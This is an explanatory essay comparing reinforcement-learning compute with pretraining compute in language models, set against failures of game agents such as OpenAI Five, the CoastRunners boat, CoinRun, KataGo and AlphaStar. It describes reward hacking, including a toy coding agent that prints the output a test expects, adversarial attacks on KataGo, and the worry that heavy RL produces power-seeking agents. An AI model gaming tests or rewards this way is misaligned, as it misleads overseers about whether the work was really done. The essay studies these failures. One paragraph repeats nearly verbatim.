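# Reinforcement learning compute relative to pretraining, and whether the failures of game-playing agents return

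## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and their compute ratio

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and is adjusted so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Large language models go through RL after pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of words of mostly human text. RL's share of computation has grown quickly. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, RL used less than two per cent as much computation as pretraining. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still described every developer's spending on RL as small, in an essay quoted in *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computation used to train AI models. Six months later xAI claimed to have used as much computation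 for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4.

Older RL systems suggest why this change may matter. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2 from reward alone, with no human games to copy. Researchers repeatedly saw game-playing agents play in ways no person would, score higher without gaining the intended skill, and exploit loopholes for points. Language models start from human text, which may protect them from these problems, but how long that protection lasts as RL grows is disputed.

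### What the two kinds of training do to a model

Before pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that define it, to make the actual next token more probable. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives a range of 5 to more than 50 trillion pretraining tokens for current models. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

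To predict how a worked solution to 347 × 28 continues, a model needs the steps of long multiplication. To continue a story in which a man must recommend a colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term "personas" for the characters that a base model learns to simulate in this way. They claim that later training mostly selects and refines one persona, the helpful Assistant.

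RL treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or text a probability. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) describes the training loop that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used. The model writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts, at each question in a batch. A check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer, gives each rollout a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and adjusts the parameters to make rollouts with above-average reward more probable and the others less probable. DeepSeek repeated this loop about 8,000 times. Researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards when the reward comes from such a check, and RL from human feedback (RLHF) when it comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

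A toy example shows the possible effect of many such updates. Suppose a base model faces programming tasks, each with an automatic test. In 99 of 100 attempts it tries to write a working program, and half of those programs pass. In the other attempt it writes a program that just prints the output the test expects, which always passes. Assume that luck alone decides whether a genuine attempt passes, so training cannot make genuine attempts more successful. An idealised update multiplies the probability of each behaviour by 1.5 raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Genuine attempts have an average reward of 0.5, so the update multiplies their probability by about 1.22 before rescaling. Printing the expected output has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by 1.5.

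| Updates | Probability of printing the expected output | Tests passed | Tasks really solved | KL divergence from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 7% | 54% | 46% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 37% | 68% | 32% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 97% | 99% | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The last column holds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probability distribution has moved from the old one. It is the sum, over all behaviours, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

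After one update the policy is almost the same as it was after pretraining, but after forty the reward determines which behaviour dominates. If every genuine attempt had passed the test, both behaviours would have been reinforced by the same factor at each step, and no number of updates would have changed the policy. The result therefore depends on both the amount of RL and the flaw in the test, and most of the argument over compute ratios is about which of them to focus on.

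Algorithms used in practice keep each step small. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method for RLHF, uses KL divergence to cap the change in each update, according to an IBM introduction to the subject. DeepSeek's method penalises departures from the current policy. These limits apply to each step, so small steps in one direction still add up, as they do in the table. To keep a model near its starting point, developers have to add a separate penalty on its distance from that point.

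### Counting the compute

The compute ratio is the compute that a developer spends on RL divided by the compute spent on pretraining the same model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The standard count for pretraining is

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the six from matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, when a token goes through the network, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Learning also requires a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value. Each of these two calculations takes as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.

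Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate the compute eighteenfold.

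RL has two costs. Writing a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass, at 6:

RL FLOP ≈ (2 × parameters × tokens generated) + (6 × parameters × tokens trained on).

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, each rollout token takes 8 FLOP per parameter, against 6 for a pretraining token. The ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is then four thirds of the number of rollout tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning would need about 11 trillion rollout tokens to match pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under one fifth of the pretraining compute. The estimate also uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token,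 but it counts 4 for generation, because DeepSeek's attention mechanism needs a lot of compute on long texts, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. The token count depends on a guess about batch size, and halving the batch size would halve the ratio.

### Why published ratios do not line up

The count above is in FLOP, while developers tend to speak of chip-hours or money. The ratio can depend on the unit, because chips seldom run at full speed and their utilisation can differ between pretraining and RL. DeepSeek's pretraining used about 23 per cent of its chips' theoretical capacity. If its RL had used the chips one fifth as efficiently, RL with one fifth of pretraining's FLOP would have taken just as many chip-hours. Epoch AI thought utilisation that low was unrealistic for DeepSeek, but another developer could spend equally on both stages and still use five times as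 many FLOP for pretraining.

"Post-training" covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A PyTorch primer for engineers uses the term for teaching models both to answer in ways that people like and to reason. We can therefore learn little about a developer's use of RL from a large reported post-training budget. The boundaries within post-training are also unclear. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without generating any rollouts. Many people classify it as RLHF, but Steven Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, groups it with imitation.

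He also wants to count it as RL when one company trains its model to imitate reasoning that another company's RL produced. The ratio leaves this out, and the practice is common enough to distort comparisons. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 10²³ FLOP, under 1 per cent of the pretraining compute of the Llama model it was derived from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated about 460 million tokens in RL, for a ratio below 0.01 per cent. Both models did well on reasoning benchmarks, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had done the same with outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini. Neither ratio includes the RL used to train DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini.

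Limited disclosure also makes the ratio hard to estimate. OpenAI's launch presentation for o3 showed it using ten times the training compute of its predecessor, o1, but the presenters did not explain the axis. Epoch AI's database attaches error bands to its figures, from a factor of three either way for "confident" entries to a factor of about 31 for "speculative" ones. A ratio of 0.5 with a tenfold error could be anything from 0.05 to 5. Byrnes's own post illustrates how little is publicly known. He first wrote, from a vague memory, that RL took more than half of training compute. He changed this to 20 per cent after a reader reported that a chatbot had estimated about that much from public models, but he still allows that the true share may be above 50 per cent.

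These figures also leave out experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI found no information on research costs, even from the more open developers, and suspects that finding suitable problems and reward models takes many parallel trials. Abandoned runs are not part of the finished model's training, so a ratio meant to explain its behaviour should exclude them, but a company's stated RL spending may well include them.

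### The concern

When RL makes only a small correction to a pretrained language model, the model should inherit most of its behaviour from human text. As RL grows, reward may shape more of that behaviour, until the model resembles a game-playing agent that can use language. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a system that gets its abilities by imitation follows the human distribution of outputs, including the vices, whereas RL reinforces the pursuit of a high score by any available means. He points to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in 2023, which he says had no RL and misbehaved badly, but in a recognisably human way. He thinks a model gets some decency from imitation and that RL dilutes it. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agreed with researchers who expect powerful future systems to have more in common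 with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with language models.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes two regimes. Relatively small amounts of RL draw out a persona that already exists in the base model, and he thought developers were still largely in this regime. He expects that enough RL on tasks that require a model to influence the world over long periods would create a coherent agent with its own goals, because a task such as running a business for profit rewards gathering resources and influence. In 2024 he gave this route to misalignment a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the highest of any route he considered. In 2025 he still found it the most worrying, and said developers had not yet really encountered it.

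Neither writer names a ratio at which things change. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, comes closer. In a comment on *The persona selection model*, a reader recalls that in the scenario, training for agency starts to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes that of pretraining. The post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* contrasts weak RL, which may only amplify existing personas, with strong RL, under which the persona frame fails. It asks where the transition occurs and how anyone could measure it.

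Observers can look for three things.

Drift is movement of the policy away from the pretrained prior, meaning the probabilities that the base model gave to behaviours before RL, whether or not the movement does harm. If the concern is right, KL divergence from the base model should grow with the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, though the result will depend on where one measures it. A colleague of one of Byrnes's readers reported that post-trained models stay close to their base models on ordinary pretraining text, but they could still differ greatly on the tasks that RL rewarded. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 text in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether the model would do a task it prefers or one it avoids. Asked to continue the user's words, the model gave 88 per cent probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other.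 The bias persisted over fifty versions of the test, while the base model stayed near even odds. Post-training had evidently changed more than the Assistant's replies, although the experiment cannot separate RL from the rest of post-training.

Drift is easier to check for in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Rewards usually depend only on the answer, so RL itself does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

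Reward overfitting means that the measured reward keeps rising while performance on what the developer intended stalls or falls. In the toy example, the pass rate rises from 50.5 to 99 per cent while the share of tasks actually solved falls to 1.4 per cent. To detect overfitting, an evaluator needs a second measure that RL never used, such as hidden tests. Brittleness is a related failure, in which strong performance collapses in situations outside training.

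A narrow exploit is a strategy that earns reward through a flaw in the task or its scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. The amount of RL directly affects whether a model finds one, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Epoch AI's assumptions for DeepSeek-R1 imply about half a billion rollouts. An exploit that the base model would attempt once in a billion tries would more likely than not never appear in that many. With a hundred times as many rollouts, it would appear about fifty times, and any one of those could start the growth shown in the table. A human prior therefore delays such discoveries but does not rule them out.

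### Whether the ratio is the right variable

Byrnes is also the most thorough critic of using compute to measure influence. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, while RL provides roughly one judgement per rollout, which may run to thousands of tokens. Based on other people's estimates, he suggests that RL might supply 0.01 per cent of the information if it used half of the compute. He also gives a made-up example in which pretraining raises the chance of success on a task from practically nothing to 0.1 per cent, and RL raises it from there to 90 per cent. In this example, pretraining contributes 322 bits of selection and RL contributes about 10.

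Byrnes's readers objected to this argument. One noted that a successful rollout changes the probability of every token in it, so a small share of the information need not mean a small share of the change to the parameters. Another argued that most of the bits encode facts about the world, and that goals and dispositions could take up very few bits and still determine how a model behaves. The second objection seems stronger to me. Byrnes answers it only in part, by pointing out that pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns, since a base model will complete "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

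The point about dispositions is more damaging, and Byrnes only partly answers it. A base model also learns goal-like patterns from pretraining. For example, it will complete "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

Another exchange under the same post was about why companies would give RL a fifth of the budget or more if it teaches so little per unit of compute. A commenter answered that companies allocate budgets by the value of the next unit spent. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns, and a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11 per cent of the remaining error that training can remove. A high ratio of RL to pretraining compute may therefore reflect these diminishing returns more than how far RL has changed the model.

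A small change can still matter over a long task. Byrnes imagines a problem that needs twenty correct steps in a row. A base model that takes the right step 10 per cent of the time will practically never solve it. If RL raises the figure to 95 per cent, the model succeeds in more than a third of its attempts, even though it could already take every step before RL. Byrnes uses the example to question a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, which claimed that long RL finds solutions entirely absent from base models. For the same reason, modest drift per token is only weak evidence that a model's behaviour over hours of work has changed little.

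Marks and colleagues take an intermediate position. They expect much heavier post-training to give models more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't belong to any persona, and they note that networks trained by RL from a random start, as in chess and Go, must have this kind of agency. But they had no sense that their model of AI assistants predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They present this only as an impression from inside one company. They also suspect that the kind of objective matters. Reusing a human-like character is an easy way to satisfy training for helpful conversation, but it might not be an easy way to satisfy training to run hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

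Hubinger thinks the main variables are how long the task is and whether it rewards seeking power and resources. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* agreed that selection over long tasks makes agents more like optimisers, but doubted that the effect would be strong enough to overcome the large share of good behaviour in the pretrained prior.

The quality of the reward and the variety of tasks are rival explanations too. On Epoch AI's assumptions, DeepSeek-R1's RL run had enough compute for about eight million questions, with 64 attempts at each. A developer with eight million different problems would use each once, while one with 100,000 would go through the set about eighty times at the same compute ratio, giving the model far more opportunity to learn the quirks of particular scorers. The context of a task can matter as much as its content. Marks and colleagues describe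 experiments in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, but not when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The training examples were essentially the same, and presumably so was the compute. These experiments used imitation rather than RL, but they make it hard to believe that the amount of compute alone determines how a model behaves.

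Dividing by pretraining compute also assumes that a longer pretraining run makes a model harder for RL to change. The toy calculation doesn't include this effect, since it depends only on the starting probability of the exploit and the number of updates. If the assumption is false, the absolute amount of RL would be the better measure, and a developer could lower the ratio by pretraining for longer without making the model any safer.

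If a high ratio of RL to pretraining compute causes drift and exploits, models with a great deal of RL should show both even when their developers designed the rewards carefully, and models with very little should be mostly free of them. If flawed rewards are the cause, exploits should appear at any ratio wherever the scorer has a flaw, and disappear once the developer fixes it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a developer with a larger RL budget usually adds more tasks, longer tasks, and scorers that nobody has had time to check.

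## OpenAI Five and KataGo: game agents without human data

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It had no pretraining, so the ratio of its reinforcement learning compute to its pretraining compute is undefined.

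### How OpenAI Five learned

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network of about 159 million parameters, with one copy controlling each hero on the team. The network acted 7.5 times per second of game time, so a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Training used PPO and started from random play. The current version played itself in 80 per cent of the training games and an older version in the rest.

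A reward only for winning would have given the agent one signal per 20,000 decisions. The team therefore used reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate results as well. A win was worth 5 points, destroying one of the enemy's barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 points per second for standing in the wrong lane (lanes are the main paths across the map). To keep the game zero-sum, the program subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. It also shrank every reward except the one for winning or losing by 40 per cent every ten minutes, so at minute 40 a barracks was worth less than 0.8 points, while a win was still worth 5.

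The developers chose these weights from their own knowledge of Dota, so the reward reflected some human judgement even though the agent was not trained on human games. Hand-written scripts also bought the agent's items. During training the developers randomized these purchases using statistics on what people usually buy, which was the system's only use of data from human games.

In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the shaping and rewarded only the result. The agent learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On that scale, a random player scores 0, a scripted bot about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG 254.

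The main run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and included about 180 days of training. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three games to the professional Team Secret, then lost both its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. In early 2019 it won all its listed games against professional teams. After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won about 99 per cent of the games played to the end.

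These results come from a restricted version of Dota. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed a few items that let one player control several units.

### Less compute than GPT-3, many more steps

Berner and colleagues estimate that the run used 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of the OG match, give or take 50. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, so the total is

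770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. By the standard formula, that took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, so OpenAI Five used roughly a fifth as much. It also used about a ninth of the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1's RL. The OpenAI Five figure covers only the learning step, while Epoch AI's includes generating the rollouts. The chips that computed OpenAI Five's actions during training cost about as much as the chips that did the learning. Doubling the OpenAI Five figure to allow for them still leaves it below a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's.

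The number of updates gives the opposite ranking. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 published versions of its parameters, with 32 updates between versions, or about 7 million updates in all, while DeepSeek ran its RL loop about 8,000 times. Each Dota update used roughly 2 million time steps of mostly fresh play, for a total of about 14 trillion time steps, or nearly 60,000 years of one team's play. The FLOP count supports this estimate, since learning from one time step takes about 6 × 159 million × 5 heroes, or 4.8 billion FLOP, and dividing 6.7 × 10²² FLOP by that also gives about 14 trillion.

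OpenAI Five could make so many updates because its network was small. Learning from one hero's decision took about 1 billion FLOP, while generating and learning from one DeepSeek-R1 token took about 300 billion.

The starting points differed even more. A policy that chooses uniformly among 8,000 actions will produce any particular sequence of ten actions, a little over a second of Dota, about once in 10³⁹ attempts. Many other sequences must work just as well, or the agent could never have learned, but it still had to learn every useful behavior starting from random actions. DeepSeek's base model could already write plausible solutions to mathematics problems, and RL had to make the good ones more common. A language model can therefore use many times OpenAI Five's RL compute and still change much less from its starting point.

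Total FLOP only loosely predicts an agent's skill, even within one game. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings, using only 150 petaflop/s-days. It beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games.

### A boat that circled for points

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and their score does not directly depend on progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained to maximise this score, which researchers assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average the agent scored 20 per cent more than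 human players.

The CoastRunners agent maximised the reward it was given. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and notes that shaping can do this unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number called its potential. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the agent receives the new state's potential minus the old one's at every move. These rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so a boat that returns to where it began gets no net reward from the trip. In CoastRunners, the boat kept its points from each lap, so it could increase its total by circling.

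OpenAI Five's reward had a similar weakness. Berner and colleagues modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, but say its theoretical guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero received reward for gaining gold and kept that reward after spending or losing the gold. Having an opponent probably limited the harm in Dota, since a team that collected gold without defending its base would lose buildings, and the game, to a copy of itself, whereas the boat's score did not depend on beating anyone.

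### CoinRun and the number of levels

An agent can also fail when its reward is exactly right. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin at the far end of the level, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can create as many as they want. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each, on training sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, and repeated the experiment five times.

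| Training levels | Success on training levels, small network | Success on new levels, small network | Success on new levels, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.3% |

The agent trained on 100 levels had the best training score and the worst score on new levels. An agent trained on unlimited levels saw about 2 million of them, so the 100-level agent probably played each level about 20,000 times, enough to memorize the layouts. Training on more levels almost eliminated the gap between training scores and scores on new levels, with the same reward and number of training steps.

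Agents needed more training levels to generalise in harder games. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99 per cent of those levels and 87 per cent of new ones, and the gap disappeared only with about 128,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also reduced overfitting on 500 CoinRun levels with standard techniques, such as penalising large parameters or covering parts of the image with coloured blocks. Making the agent's actions more random helped most.

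This experimental result supports the idea that task variety matters as well as the compute ratio. A developer could not detect the problem from a high score on the training tasks.

### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, in which players place stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. It learns by playing against itself. Its neural network rates possible moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The network is trained to predict both the move the search selects and the winner. When the search examines 4,096 positions (called visits) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

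Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played thousands of games against a frozen copy of it and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. When the researchers blocked this attack, a second adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo responded too late to save it. This cyclic attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions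 per move. The second adversary used less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute.

The adversaries were bad at Go and lost easily to amateurs. They beat KataGo only by exploiting one weakness in it. Human experts learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several other superhuman Go programs without computer help.

A human novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of teaching a program to do the same. The first was to add positions from the attack to self-play training. KataGo's developer had already done this, so they tested the resulting networks. The second was nine rounds of training in which a new attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat the attacker. The third was to train a Go program with a vision transformer instead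 of the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use, in case that type of network caused the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Makes the victim give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
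| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, with crowded surroundings | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks that the programs had already met. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers. Attacking had also become harder, since the separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But the attackers still took little compute to train. The one that took two stones used 6 per cent of its victim's training compute, and the separately trained one used less than 5 per cent. To a person the new rings were only slight variations on the old one, but the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger.

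Changing the network architecture didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may rarely see the strange positions that a deliberately odd opponent creates. If both copies misjudge a ring, self-play gives neither an incentive to set one up. The researchers suggest training against a wider range of opponents, but they did not test this.

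OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent win rate over four days of games against the public is good evidence of general skill, but the KataGo results suggest that it is weak evidence against hidden weaknesses. An opponent trained specifically to find such a weakness would be a much harder test.

### Scaling up in Starpilot and Craftax

If RL reaches large budgets, developers will want to predict its results from small runs, as they already do for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether this is possible in two games with program-generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. In Craftax, an agent fights enemies and finds its way down through a series of levels. The agents started from random parameters and learned with A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward.

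The researchers defined compute as FLOP per frame, their measure of model size, multiplied by the number of frames the agent saw. They searched for the best batch size and learning rate at budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then for the best model size at budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. In both games, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model was therefore about 2.7 times as large and saw about 3.7 times as many frames.

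Average reward per game was hard to extrapolate, and in Craftax it did not follow a simple curve even over the small runs. The researchers replaced it with a version of the Elo rating used in chess. They ran every finished agent on the same 1,024 reserved levels and compared the agents in pairs, counting the one with the higher reward on each level as the winner. They calculated each agent's rating from its win rates, with the random policy set at zero. The rating depends only on which agent did better, so a sudden jump in the size of the rewards doesn't distort it. It rose by about 224 points in Craftax and 241 in Starpilot for every tenfold increase in compute.

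They then trained one agent per game at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest budget used to fit the rating curve. The Craftax agent was rated 2,186, against a prediction of 2,267. An agent with the predicted rating would have beaten it on about 61 per cent of levels, so the forecast was somewhat too high but still useful. The agent scored 54.0 per cent on the Craftax benchmark, where the best previously published result was 20.6 per cent. It trained on 135 billion frames, against 4 billion for the earlier agent, so the higher score does not show that it learned more from each frame.

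The trend also had an exception in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this happened because of the order in which agents learn skills. An agent gets reward for defeating enemies and for entering a dungeon, and fighting is the easier skill. At about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP the agents learned to enter the dungeon, and their success at fighting fell because the first level does not require fighting. An agent that swaps one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model gained from seeing more frames on the same compute budget. The researchers connect this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. Their records of which achievements the agents unlocked fit the explanation, but they did not test it by changing the game's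 rewards.

The Elo measure ranks agents by the reward they collect, so if the reward is flawed, the agent that best exploits the flaw will rank first. The circling boat, for example, would have outranked most human racers. The study was also limited to a single algorithm and used far less compute than language models do. Its 10¹⁹ FLOP is about one sixty-thousandth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL.

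### Which failures need the absence of a prior

CoinRun is the clearest evidence that narrow training conditions can cause overfitting and that more varied ones can fix it. None of its agents were pretrained, and only those trained on too few levels overfitted badly. Pretraining might reduce the number of levels an agent needs, but the experiment did not test this.

The CoastRunners exploit came from the reward. OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. An agent that began by imitating people would seldom try circling in the lagoon. But if it discovered how many points this earned, further training on the same score would still favour circling, so removing the incentive requires a better reward.

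KataGo's case is less certain. People quickly see when a ring of stones is in danger, which suggests that some broader understanding would help. But Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models, which learned from human-made data, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. Human games might not have helped KataGo much if they seldom contain the strange positions that the adversaries create. The evidence favours narrow training conditions as the cause, though the lack of a prior may have contributed.

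An agent without a prior has nothing to drift from, but we can observe how far its behaviour ends up from a human's. OpenAI Five at first favoured large early battles over gathering resources, but its play became more human as it improved. Some differences remained, such as moving heroes around the map more often and attacking with badly injured heroes when the risk was worth taking. In Dota, where human experts already play well, the reward itself pushed the agent towards some human habits, but it would not do so in a task where the best-scoring behaviour looks nothing like a person's.

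## AlphaStar, VPT and Diplomacy: game agents that started from human play

Some game-playing agents first learn to imitate people, much as language models do, and then go through long RL. DeepMind's AlphaStar did this for the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI's VPT for Minecraft, and several agents from Meta for the board game Diplomacy. In all three projects, the researchers penalised the agent for moving away from the policy learned from human play, and also trained agents without that penalty.

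### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained neural networks to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games between players in the top 22 per cent. They then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84 per cent of ranked human players.

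AlphaStar then trained with RL for 44 days. An agent earned 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a defeat, with none of the points OpenAI Five gave for gold or buildings. AlphaStar used human data to guide training instead. RL started from the imitation policy, and a KL penalty throughout training discouraged agents from departing from that policy's action probabilities. Agents also sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first twenty buildings and units) from a human game.

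Vinyals and colleagues use an example to explain why the penalty is needed. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it cannot yet use them well. Random exploration will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The penalty keeps such human strategies in the agent's repertoire until they start to win games.

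AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. RL probably used far more compute than imitation, unless the imitation stage went over the recorded games many dozens of times. AlphaStar made a decision about every 370 milliseconds, or 1,600 times in a ten-minute game, so the recorded games hold roughly 3 billion decisions from both players. During RL, each of the twelve agents in training had a learner that processed 50,000 decisions per second, or about 190 billion in 44 days.

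To find out how much the human data mattered, the researchers trained simplified agents on one map for 10 billion steps. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| Imitation, then RL with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
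| The same, with human build orders | 1,540 |

RL without the penalty scored only 84 points above imitation alone, and adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. The agent trained without human data scored lowest, but that result is less informative because OpenAI Five learned a comparably complex game from scratch, though with shaped rewards and about 14 trillion time steps.

The human prior also seems to have kept AlphaStar from some unfair tactics, according to Vinyals and colleagues. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map and target points outside the camera view more precisely than a person can, but it did not seem to exploit these abilities. Even with the human prior, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392 when they removed the cap on actions per minute, possibly because it spent its training perfecting the control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

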